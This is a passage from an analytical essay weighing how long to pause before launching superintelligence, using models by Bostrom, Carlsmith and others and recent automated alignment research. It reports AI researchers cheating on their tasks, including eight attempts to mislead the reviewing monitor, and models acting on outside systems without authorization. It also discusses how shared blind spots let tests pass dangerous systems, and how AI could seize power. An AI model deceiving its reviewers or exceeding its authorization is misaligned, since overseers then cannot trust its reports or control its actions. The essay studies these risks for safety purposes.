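Best delays of 1.3 and 6.3 years recur because safety progress slows sharply at those points. Bostrom describes the effect of a lower death rate at 3 percent discounting as fairly limited, because most of the safety gains come early and impatience for a better life is still a reason not to wait even when hardly anyone is dying. That description fits starting risks of 20 percent or less, but at 80 percent the best delay nearly triples. The delays are longer still at 1.5 percent discounting, though part of that increase may come from the lower discount rate.

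A treatment for ageing would also create a new conflict between age groups. People who expected to live long enough to receive it could accept a delay, but those who would die before it arrived would be much worse off than everyone else, who could expect far longer lives. Bostrom notes that if the worse-off group's interests get extra weight for that reason, the launch should come sooner than the average person would want.

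### If only superintelligence can deliver the gains

If tools cannot slow ageing, everyone faces today's death rate throughout the pause, and the best delay in the running example returns to 9.4 years. It could be shorter, because AI just below superintelligence might make the world more dangerous. Bostrom mentions new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones and political instability. He thinks that if death rates change dramatically around the time superintelligence becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall. If the death rate doubled to 5 percent a year, the best delay in the running example would be 4.3 years.

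Benefits other than longer life might also be inseparable from launch. People who discount the future and expect a much better life after launch have a reason to hurry, but that reason would disappear if tools could make life equally good before launch. For these people, tools that raised incomes or relieved chronic pain could therefore justify a longer pause even without saving lives. For humanity's long-term future, the most important separable benefits are defences against pandemics and war, because they reduce the chance of a catastrophe during the pause.

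Even with very good tools, people would lose a lot if they never built superintelligence. If tools doubled the average time people have left from 40 years to 80, a successful launch of superintelligence would still offer 1,400 years. Carlsmith gives two reasons for treating tool AI as a temporary stage. The first is that giving up the main benefits of superintelligence might be acceptable for a while but could be catastrophic if permanent. The second is that a permanent ban would need permanent enforcement, which would be hard to sustain and possibly dangerous in itself. The idealized conditions remove only the second reason.

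Aguirre would also let humanity decide later whether to build more powerful systems, once it had the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. He and Carlsmith therefore disagree more about how much people would miss during the tool stage than about whether it should be permanent. Carlsmith adds that safety research has to continue in the meantime, whether ordinary researchers, safe AI systems, or people with enhanced intelligence do it.

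## How fast safety improves during a delay

The best length for a pause depends heavily on how quickly safety research would lower misalignment risk, but nobody has measured this. The running example assumes that the risk falls by 10 percent a year. All the rates in Bostrom's tables are also assumptions, and he thinks some of them may be unrealistically extreme.

### What the number stands for

To measure the rate of safety progress, someone would have to estimate the chance that a launch would end in catastrophe, then estimate it again a year later. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so both estimates would rest on judgement rather than a record of past launches. If an expert said 50 percent one year and 45 percent the next, the drop might reflect a change of mind rather than progress in safety.

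Bostrom's rate also combines making a system less dangerous with learning how dangerous it already is. Learning more does not lower the estimated risk on average, because test results can raise the estimate as well as lower it. A steady yearly fall in risk therefore has to come from making systems safer or from better precautions around them.

The formula measures a delay in calendar years, but the risk falls because of the work people do in those years. Suppose a year of research at today's pace would remove a tenth of the remaining risk. A five-year pause would then lower a 50 percent risk to about 30 percent. If the pause halved the pace of research, the risk would fall only to 38 percent. If AI researchers did ten years' worth of work every year, it would fall to about 0.3 percent. In each case, about 4 percent of people now alive would die during the five years, assuming a death rate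 that rises with age. If the pause also stopped safety research, just as many would die, but the risk would still be 50 percent.

Some steps in research are hard to speed up. If people spend half the time on a project checking its results, making everything else 100 times faster will only double the overall pace.

Restraint might also make each hour of research more useful, because the systems researchers study would stay the same during a pause. Without restraint, each generation of systems brings new problems while researchers are still working on the old ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that as AI systems become more capable, their work becomes harder to check and they have more ways to misbehave.

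### Whether researchers would have the systems they need

Restraint could slow safety research by denying researchers the systems they most need to study. Bostrom says that until superintelligence is close, researchers have to rely on theory and weaker precursors, without knowing which algorithms and designs the real system will use. They would learn more from more capable systems, but building them would also bring the danger closer.

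The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause in 2023, when the strongest available model was GPT-4. She compared alignment to other kinds of engineering, in which people build something, see what goes wrong and correct it. She thought researchers could already align GPT-4 and weaker models quite well, so a pause that limited them to those models would leave them little to learn. She also thought alignment research was almost inseparable from work on capabilities. Training language models on human feedback, for example, had made them both better behaved and more useful.

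Her historical evidence came from the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thought very little of this had helped and some of it had misled people. She pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leader in the theoretical work, had admitted failure. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become accepted because nobody could test them.

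The years before 2020 are a poor guide to a pause that allows experiments. Researchers had no capable models then because nobody had built any, whereas a pause would leave them with every model that already existed. Belrose may also have underestimated how much work there was to do on weaker models. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported large reductions in deception and other failures in models with between two and seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Those models are tiny by current standards. (Some of the failures, such as giving in to users who try to trick the model, are ones that Belrose did not count as misalignment.)

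Later events support Belrose's point about feedback. In September 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. The company learned what to test for because a capable system had misbehaved, which is how Belrose expected alignment to progress. But people could not safely learn about a superintelligence this way.

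The restrictions on researchers during a pause would depend on what it forbids. The strictest version would stop nearly all AI work indefinitely. Researchers could still work on theory, but they could not experiment on existing models or use AI to help them. A narrower restraint would stop developers from building more capable systems but let researchers study, modify and run existing ones. Carlsmith prefers this kind and considers alignment research on real AI systems the main purpose of restraint. The rules would have to give researchers access to sufficiently capable models and enough computing power to run them.

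Carlsmith accepts that there could be reasons to stop everything, including alignment research. People might believe that alignment research has no chance of succeeding with anything like current AI, or that it would probably lead to breakthroughs in capability. A complete halt might also be simpler to agree on at first. But people would then need some other way to make a later launch safer.

The narrower restraint would limit researchers much less today than in 2023, when they could have used GPT-4 mainly as a subject for experiments. The best models of 2026 can also design and run experiments, so researchers could use them to speed up their work even if nobody built anything stronger.

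### Human and automated researchers

During a pause, people could do alignment research themselves, have AI systems do it, or first try to produce more intelligent researchers. The table compares these approaches, mostly following Carlsmith.

| Use of the time | Likely speed | Main bottleneck | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alignment research | Slow | Few researchers, working at human speed | Other dangers during a long wait |
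| Automated alignment research | Potentially very fast | Computing power and people's ability to check the results | Convincing but mistaken conclusions, or sabotage |
| Biological enhancement of human intelligence | More than a decade | Developing the method, then human speed again | Enhanced people seeking power |
| Computer emulation of human brains | Slow without help from AI | Biological experiments | Enhanced minds seeking power, and lessons that help people build dangerous AI |

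Human research has the advantage that people do not have to trust an AI's work. But Carlsmith expects that human researchers would need a very long time if alignment is hard. Automated researchers could work faster, and developers could run many copies at once. In the August experiments, an automated researcher also cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150.

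The automated researchers in those experiments were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Their task was to reduce ten well-known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). Five copies worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain the model, wrote the code and shared their results. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on a single chip.

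Chen and colleagues scored each attempt on three to five public tests by how much it closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. A method scored zero overall unless it improved the model's score on every test. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also forbade the copies from training on a stronger AI's answers, and kept one test for each failure hidden.

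The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the hidden test score, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the copies worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

The experiment also included proposals from 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the human proposals. These averages exaggerate the difference between the best results, since Anthropic says Claude's best method for deception did only 20 percent better than the best human one. The researchers also could not test and improve their ideas, whereas Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Claude overtook the best human proposal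 after an average of 6.4 hours, and starting from a human idea did not improve its results. The experiment shows that repeated trial and error can beat a single untested expert proposal, but it does not show how well Claude would do against experts with the same opportunity to experiment.

A further test is closer to how people might use automated researchers during a pause. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been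 trying to raise the score on this same audit, and the comparison did not cover any other failures.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on a problem closer to superintelligence. People supervising an AI more capable than they are need a way for a weak teacher to train a strong student. The researchers used a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. They scored each training method by how much it closed the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's best possible performance. Two people closed 23 percent of the gap in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97 percent in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

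The copies' best method closed 94 percent of the gap on unseen mathematics problems and 47 percent on coding. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. They tried only one method this way, so the failure may not mean much. But Anthropic says that automated researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. This somewhat supports Belrose's worry that lessons from weak models might not apply to stronger ones.

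*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another automated system, which reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with very little human help. All these results come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, or from its fellowship programme, so independent replication would be valuable. The developers of all three systems have published their code.

### What fixing known failures shows about superintelligence

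These experiments show that automated researchers can quickly fix problems that people already know how to measure, but not how quickly misalignment risk would fall. A method that closes 85 percent of the gap on tests of deception has not removed 85 percent of the chance that a superintelligence would deceive people, let alone 85 percent of the chance of catastrophe. Chen and colleagues later gave their paper a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

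Suppose half of a 50 percent misalignment risk came from failures that researchers could measure and the other half from failures that nobody had noticed. If automated research removed 85 percent of the measurable part in a year, the total risk would fall to about 29 percent. Progress that fast would justify a year's delay on almost any view. But fixing the remaining measurable failures would lower the risk only to 25 percent, even though test scores would then be perfect.

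Chen and colleagues acknowledge that automated researchers cannot work on a failure that is too new or rare for anyone to have made a test for it. They also did not check whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They suggest using the history of earlier models to predict which failures the next ones will have. This could help if progress is gradual, but developers of the first superintelligence would have no earlier one to learn from.

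Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, think that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. They argue that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research are not plotting against anyone. Alignment involves many judgements that people cannot reliably check, such as how far good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere. If people train AI on their own flawed judgements, it will learn to make mistakes that they do not notice. It may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name from which the model can work out that it is being tested.

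They also worry about how researchers combine the evidence. If ten tests each have an even chance of missing a dangerous system, and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about one time in a thousand, but if they share the same blind spot, all ten will miss it half the time. Copies of the same AI are especially likely to share blind spots because they had the same training. Many favourable results could therefore be much weaker evidence than they appear.

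In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like these, but with superintelligence, people might discover the mistake only after the launch. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe, while people check that every step is small. The experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 involved one such step, between models that both scored over 150 on a capability index and were only two points apart. Even if each step independently had a 95 percent chance of success, ten in a row would succeed only about 60 percent of the time.

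The automated researchers sometimes cheat, too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the AI resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitoring worked partly because Claude tended to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models might not. Working in teams may make the problem worse, since Anthropic reports that groups of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

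Human research has many of the same weaknesses, as Bowkis and colleagues accept, so it may still be worth automating as much as possible and spending the time saved on checking. Anthropic thinks the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from coming up with ideas to evaluating them. If so, a pause would help mainly by giving people time to check what the automated researchers had produced. This checking might go much more slowly than the experiments suggest.

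### Making people smarter first

Yudkowsky and Soares would use the delay to make people more intelligent and then leave alignment to those people, a strategy Carlsmith calls "pause and enhance". They think even today's greatest geniuses are not intelligent enough to solve alignment. In their view, researchers would have to be so intelligent that they never trusted a plan that was going to fail.

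Carlsmith expects any approach that relies on improving biological brains to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop a working method, produce people with the enhancement, and then wait for those people to solve the problem. AI could speed up the biological research, but the enhanced researchers would still be few and would still think at the speed of a human brain. If the method worked only on embryos, the first of these researchers would take around two decades to grow up.

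About a fifth of people now alive would die over 20 years, assuming a death rate that rises with age. If the enhanced researchers could then launch superintelligence with a 5 percent risk of misalignment, an average person would have a 76 percent chance of living to see a successful launch. Ordinary research would do about as well if it cut the risk by a tenth each year from a starting point of 50 percent, giving a 77 percent chance after 15 years. But if the risk were 99 percent and ordinary research could not reduce it, the chance would be 1 percent without enhancement, compared with 76 percent with it. The case for enhancement therefore depends mostly on whether ordinary and automated research would fail. The wait is less of an objection when considering humanity's survival, because a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 2 percent over 20 years.

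Enhancement would also bring its own dangers. Carlsmith points out that much more intelligent people might try to seize power, for the same reasons that an AI might. Their existence would also raise ethical questions about how others treated them and what it would mean for everyone else. And they might eventually need to experiment on advanced AI systems, which would bring back the problem of access.

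Whole brain emulation could avoid the slowness of biology. Scientists would copy the structure of a human brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce the person's abilities and motives. The emulated researchers could run faster than biological brains, and in many copies. Carlsmith says experts have recently become more optimistic, partly because studies suggest that a map of a brain's connections might be enough to recover some of its behaviour. But he thinks emulations that people could trust as they trust other humans are still a long way off. He cites an estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so a large increase in effort could make a big difference.

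Advanced AI could also speed this up, and Carlsmith sees a rapid AI-assisted programme as a serious option for people who distrust automated alignment research. But the programme would still depend on slow experiments with living brains, and he expects capable automated researchers to arrive first. Some people also worry that learning how brains work would help developers build dangerous AI. He considers this a minor objection if restraint is working, and under idealized conditions nobody could use the knowledge to build a forbidden system.

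### Diminishing returns

Progress on safety will probably slow during a delay, whoever does the research. Researchers tend to try the most promising ideas first, and Bostrom expects that eventually only fundamental problems will remain. He also expects the pace to change with the stage of development, but progress could slow even if the AI systems stayed the same.

Suppose half of a 50 percent misalignment risk comes from easier problems and falls by half each year, while the other half comes from harder ones and falls by 2 percent a year. The total risk falls by about a quarter in the first year, to 37 percent. It falls by less than a tenth in the fourth year and by only about 2 percent in the tenth. Someone who extrapolated from the first year would expect the risk to be below 3 percent after ten years, but it would be about 20 percent.

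In this example, with Bostrom's death rate, an average person should stop waiting after less than four years, when the risk is about 25 percent. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival should wait more than 80 years if the hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Both should wait through the first few years, while research is still dealing with the easier problems.

Automated research could also slow down if experiments take longer. Chen and colleagues point out that their method depends on short experiments. In 48 hours, an agent can complete at most 96 half-hour training runs, but only one two-day trial. Harder failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such trials to observe them reliably. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A pause would stop this gap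 from widening, but it would not shorten the trials. Researchers would have to run more of them at once or find quick tests that reliably predicted the results of long ones.

### Preparing for more than misalignment

People could use the delay to prepare for advanced AI in other ways. Carlsmith mentions strengthening checks and balances within and between countries, so that nobody could use AI to take permanent control. People could also try to improve how they reason, cooperate and make decisions together before deciding whether to build superintelligence.

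Such preparation could matter a lot even if alignment succeeded, because an aligned superintelligence might still serve a dictator. The launch model leaves this risk out if it includes only misalignment. But it is harder to tell when institutions are ready than when a technical problem is solved, and more preparation may always be of some use. Carlsmith is wary of calls to slow down and grow wiser, because they can always sound reasonable in theory while ignoring the practical downsides of a delay.

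Much of this work would also need calendar time. Automated researchers might draft a constitution in an afternoon, but people would still have to debate it, adopt it and see how it worked. Carlsmith makes a similar point about capability restraint itself. He thinks AI labour may advance restraint less than it advances alignment research, because restraint depends on the decisions of people and institutions.

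Conditions could also get worse during the wait. Technical knowledge rarely disappears, so alignment research is unlikely to go backwards, but Carlsmith warns that power could easily become more concentrated. The idealized conditions rule out a power grab by the people who enforce the pause, but a government or company could still use existing AI to weaken its opponents.

Suppose the misalignment risk is 10 percent and the risk of someone using an aligned superintelligence to establish a permanent dictatorship is 20 percent. The chance of avoiding both is 72 percent. If a year's pause lowered the misalignment risk to 9 percent and the risk of dictatorship to 18 percent, that chance would rise to 75 percent. If the risk of dictatorship rose to 22 percent instead, the chance would fall to 71 percent, even though alignment research had made the same progress.

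## At which stage of development a pause buys most

As long as the background hazard stays the same, a year of delay leads to as many deaths early in the development of AI as it does later. But it may improve safety much more at one stage than at another. People who could pause perfectly should therefore pause when research lowers the misalignment risk fastest. Bostrom thinks this is after developers have built a system that they could launch as superintelligence but before they launch it.

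### Bostrom's stages

In Bostrom's multiphase model, Phase 1 runs from now until developers first have a system they could launch. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and the launch. During Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems, and he assumes they reduce the misalignment risk by 5 or 10 percent a year. In Phase 2 they can work on the real system, raising its capabilities slowly, probing it for failures, adding safeguards and using it as a research assistant. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", and then diminishing returns.

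He splits Phase 2 into four stages. In half of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years (Phase 2a), 25 percent over the next year (2b), 5 percent a year for five years (2c) and 2 percent a year after that (2d). In the other half, the rate in Phase 2c is 10 percent a year.

The risk at a given date is the starting risk multiplied by the share that each phase leaves. Phase 2a lasts 0.3 years, so it leaves 0.3^0.3, or about 70 percent, of the risk. Phase 2b leaves 75 percent of what remains, and Phase 2c leaves 0.95^5, or 77 percent, of that. A risk of 50 percent falls to 35 percent in under four months, to 26 percent after 1.3 years and to 20 percent after 6.3 years. Halving it again at the final rate would take another 34 years.

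Bostrom works out the best pause for eight versions of this schedule, with a Phase 1 of 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, and for seven starting risks between 1 and 99 percent. He uses his yearly hazard of 2.5 percent and assumes that people discount future years at 3 percent, expect life after launch to be twice as good, and value each extra year somewhat less than the one before. The best pause is 1.3 years or less in 43 of the 56 cases, including 12 in which people should launch as soon as they can. It never exceeds 6.3 years, so on these assumptions people should never wait into the slow final stage.

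A longer Phase 1 shortens the pause, because researchers have already removed part of the risk by the time the system exists. With a risk of 80 percent today, the best pause is 6.3 years if the system is ready now, 1.3 years if it arrives after 10 years of 5 percent progress, and under four months after 20 years of 10 percent progress.

### Where the two views part

The launch threshold depends on the rate of progress, so it changes from stage to stage. The next table shows the threshold for an average person with Bostrom's hazard and for humanity with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Both cases assume that the system exists now, the misalignment risk starts at 50 percent, and every year of life counts equally.

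| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage | Threshold for an average person | Threshold for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 26% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 20% | 32% | 1.9% |
| 2d | no limit | 2% | keeps falling slowly | 54% | 4.7% |

During Phases 2a and 2b, the risk is far above both thresholds, so waiting is right on either view. When Phase 2c begins, the risk is 26 percent. Research has just slowed, which raises the average person's threshold from 8 to 32 percent, so that person should now want to launch. Bostrom's table also gives a pause of 1.3 years for this case. Someone concerned with humanity's survival should wait through all of Phase 2c and another 72 years, until the risk has fallen to 4.7 percent.

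| Launch after | Misalignment risk at launch | Average person's chance of living to see a successful launch | Humanity's chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3.6 months | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| 1.3 years | 26% | 72% | 74% |
| 6.3 years | 20% | 68% | 79% |
| 20 years | 15% | 51% | 83% |
| 78 years | 4.7% | 13% | 88% |

The first 1.3 years of a pause raise both chances by more than 20 percentage points. The next 77 years raise humanity's chance by another 14 points, but almost everyone now alive would die before the launch. People who disagree completely about how much future generations matter can therefore agree on a short late pause and only need to settle their disagreement when the pause ends.

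They could agree for longer if the death rate Bostrom assumes is too high for a short delay, as it seems to be, judging by the actual number of deaths. With a death rate that starts at 0.75 percent a year and rises with age, the average person's threshold at the start of Phase 2c is about 12 percent. That person should then wait the full 6.3 years and launch at a risk of 20 percent. Someone with only five years left should want to launch after Phase 2a.

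A lower starting risk narrows the gap between the average person's best pause and humanity's by shortening humanity's. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the best pause for the average person with Bostrom's hazard is 3.6 months, and humanity's is 6.3 years instead of 78.

Comparing the current risk with the current threshold works in these examples because each stage is slower than the one before. It fails if a faster stage lies ahead. Suppose the risk is 30 percent and will fall by 2 percent a year for two years before rapid progress like that of Phases 2a and 2b begins. Because the risk is below the current threshold of 54 percent, the comparison would favor launching immediately. But an immediate launch gives about 980 expected years of life, while waiting 3.3 years gives about 1,100.

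### Speeding up the approach

If research is most productive once the real system exists, slowing down beforehand could be a mistake. Bostrom tests this by letting people shorten or skip Phase 1 and choose the length of the pause. In 34 of the 42 cases where the system would otherwise be at least five years away, the best launch date is earlier than the system's default arrival date.

Bostrom advises building the system quickly and then pausing before launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is ten years away, the misalignment risk is 50 percent, and research removes 5 percent of that risk each year until the system is built. If people can build the system at once, they should do so, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 8.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. If the system is 20 years away, they should bring the launch forward by about a decade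 even when the starting risk is 99 percent.

This advice depends heavily on his person-affecting view. In the example with a ten-year Phase 1, speeding up raises an average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 64 to 72 percent, but it also raises the risk at launch from 16 to 26 percent and lowers humanity's chance of surviving from 83 to 74 percent. Anyone who cares mainly about the long-term future should therefore prefer to keep the ten years of research.

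The advice also depends on the death rate. With the lower rate that rises with age, someone who does not discount future years should want to launch in about 10.4 years, less than a year sooner than if nobody sped anything up. Someone who discounts at 3 percent and expects life to be twice as good should still want to launch after about two years. In this example, the case for hurrying through Phase 1 comes mostly from impatience for a better life and much less from the number of people who would die waiting.

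The model also seems optimistic about the size of the windfall. It assumes that researchers who reach the system tomorrow make as much progress in the following months as researchers who have had ten years to prepare. But the researchers who reach it tomorrow would have had less time to develop methods for looking inside the system or for checking the work of AI assistants. In the example, Phases 2a and 2b together remove 48 percent of the risk. If rushing reduced this to less than about 31 percent, it would leave the average person worse off, even with Bostrom's hazard. Preparation could also make the windfall smaller, since researchers might solve some of the problems in advance, but that would hardly be a reason to avoid preparing.

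### Reasons to pause earlier

A late pause leaves people waiting in a world that already has very capable AI. If others can use similar systems to make weapons or disrupt politics, the background hazard may be higher than it was before anyone built them. Bostrom takes this as a reason to keep late pauses short. In his tables for a world five years from the capability, with a starting risk of 95 percent and 5 percent yearly progress, doubling the death rate from the start of Phase 2 cuts the best pause from 5 years to 1.3.

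The same danger is also a reason to do some of the waiting earlier. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year now but would be 0.5 percent once the system exists, and people want ten years of research at 5 percent progress in addition to the rapid gains of Phases 2a and 2b. Humanity's chance of a good outcome is about 83 percent if they do the ten years of research before building the system, and about 80 percent if they do it afterwards at the same rate. Long, slow research is therefore better done before the dangerous systems spread, and only the work that needs the real system has to wait for it.

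People might also miss the right moment for a late pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of that year, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He warns that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. If it moved fast enough, developers might already have a dangerous system before they had finished testing an earlier one that was clearly too weak to be dangerous.

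The idealized conditions assume that people decide rationally, but not that they always know which stage they have reached. Suppose they have an even chance of recognizing the moment for the 1.3-year pause and otherwise launch at once. Humanity's chance of surviving then falls from 74 to 62 percent. A five-year pause now with 5 percent yearly progress, followed by a launch without a late pause, would give 61 percent. A late pause is therefore much less attractive if people would probably miss the moment. Carlsmith thinks a wiser civilization would restrain AI most as it approached transformative systems, but he wants people to "build the brakes" in advance so that they have the option.

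AI systems could also do harm before launch. Amodei notes incidents across the industry in 2026 in which AI companies' models acted on outside computer systems without authorization during training or testing. Bostrom's model leaves out this danger because it counts misalignment risk only at launch.

If keeping and studying the system carried a 1 percent yearly risk of existential catastrophe, humanity's best pause in the example would fall from 78 years to 6.3, though the rapid early work would still be worth doing. At the end of Phase 2b, waiting is worthwhile for humanity unless the total hazard exceeds about 10 percent a year, but by the start of Phase 2d that limit has fallen to half a percent. A late pause with a dangerous system should therefore be short and spent on research, and a civilization that wanted to wait for decades would do better to wait before building the system.

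People could also build the system, learn from it for a year and then switch it off for good. They would keep what they had learned and could safely continue other research. This works only if they can be sure no copy is still running.

Developers could instead stop just short of the dangerous system and study its predecessor. Whether this is better depends on how much researchers could learn about the dangerous system from the weaker one. If the weaker system's failures closely resembled those of superintelligence, researchers could get most of the benefit of studying superintelligence directly, with much less danger. But if the important failures appeared only in superintelligence, they would spend the pause on the wrong problems.

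### Overhang

Critics of a pause often worry about an "overhang", a stock of unused progress. If restraint stops developers from training more capable systems while chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep finding better algorithms, developers could quickly make a large jump when the pause ends. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. The jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, and society would have had no chance to learn from weaker systems along the way. In the extreme case, people could run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware by the time the pause ended, and nobody could govern their use.

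A short late pause would create a fairly small overhang, but a long pause could create a very large one. If better algorithms kept halving the required computing power every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, the same chips would be about four times as effective after 1.3 years and about 180 times as effective after five years. Any improvement in the chips themselves would add to this.

Most of this problem disappears under idealized conditions. If restraint binds everyone, it can cover chip production and algorithmic research as well as the training of new systems. People can also end it in steps, allowing a modest increase in capability each time and checking the results before allowing another. The dangerous jump happens only if developers use all the accumulated progress at once, which rational developers who can coordinate would not do.

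Even under idealized conditions, avoiding the jump has drawbacks. Freezing hardware would delay some benefits unrelated to superintelligence, because better chips would also help people run narrow tools for medicine. A gradual release would also take time. If it lasted two years, about 1.5 percent of people now alive would die in that period, though safety research could continue. Society would still need this time to adjust to systems it had never seen during the pause.

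In the real world, overhang matters most for early pauses, because it could remove the chance to pause later, when time is more valuable. Two years of progress at 5 percent a year remove about a tenth of the misalignment risk, whereas Phase 2a removes 30 percent in under four months. An early pause would not be worthwhile if the jump that followed it left no time for a late one. Under idealized conditions, people never have to choose between the two, because they can pause again whenever it is worthwhile.

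### Amodei's extra year or two

In September 2026, Amodei called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly, without halting training or technical progress. He argues that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. He believes that if developers spent "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

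He cares about the stage for much the same reason as Bostrom. He thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the time. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, and studying them to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the extra time would go to running AI companies more carefully, alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

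Amodei's year or two is close in length to the 1.3 years that recur in Bostrom's tables, but it comes at an earlier stage. Bostrom would pause once a launchable system exists, while Amodei wants the time before models become critically capable. Bostrom assumes only 5 or 10 percent progress a year in that earlier period. At 5 percent, two years would lower a misalignment risk of 50 percent to 45 percent, which few people would call a great reduction. At 25 percent a year, the rate Bostrom assumes for Phase 2b, the risk would fall to 28 percent. Amodei gives no figures, but his claim of a great reduction is plausible only if work on today's models already achieves something like the progress Bostrom expects later.

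Even so, two years is short compared with the best delays in these models when the risk is high. In the running example, the best delay ranges from 9.4 years for an average person with Bostrom's hazard to 38 years for humanity. At a starting risk of 5 percent, an average person should not wait at all, but humanity should wait 16 years. So someone could reasonably object that Amodei asks for too much only if they think the risk is low, expect little from research, or care mainly about people alive now.

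A slowdown spreads the extra time across a series of increasingly capable systems, while a pause concentrates it at one stage. If developers took four years over steps that would otherwise take two, researchers would gain two years without having to recognize one critical moment in advance. They could also learn something from each new system about the next, but they would face the dangers of each system as it arrived.

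Several of Amodei's rivals agreed with him. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called the direction correct but said the details needed work. However, the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Those refusals matter a great deal in practice, but they do not bear on whether a slowdown that everyone joined would be good.

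The more relevant disagreement is over how much time is needed to make AI safe. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but he wants developers to slow down for what he calls the most treacherous stretch of the journey. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

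In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. He does not believe people are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI helps with the research. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. That signal would be unnecessary under idealized conditions, but his estimate of the time needed would still apply.

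In the launch model, if the misalignment risk starts at 50 percent, research would have to remove about 86 percent of the remaining risk each year to lower it to 1 percent in two years. At 25 percent a year, this would take between 13 and 14 years. If the risk starts at 5 percent, a rate of about 55 percent a year would lower it to 1 percent in two years. Amodei's optimism therefore requires either a low starting risk or much faster progress than Bostrom assumes for Phase 1, and Lifland's longer timetable follows from doubting both.

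Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a reason to doubt that progress would be so fast. He disagrees with Amodei that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But if the same methods would not work on superintelligence, a company could spend two years making its current models behave almost perfectly and barely reduce the misalignment risk.

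## What evidence should start and end a restraint

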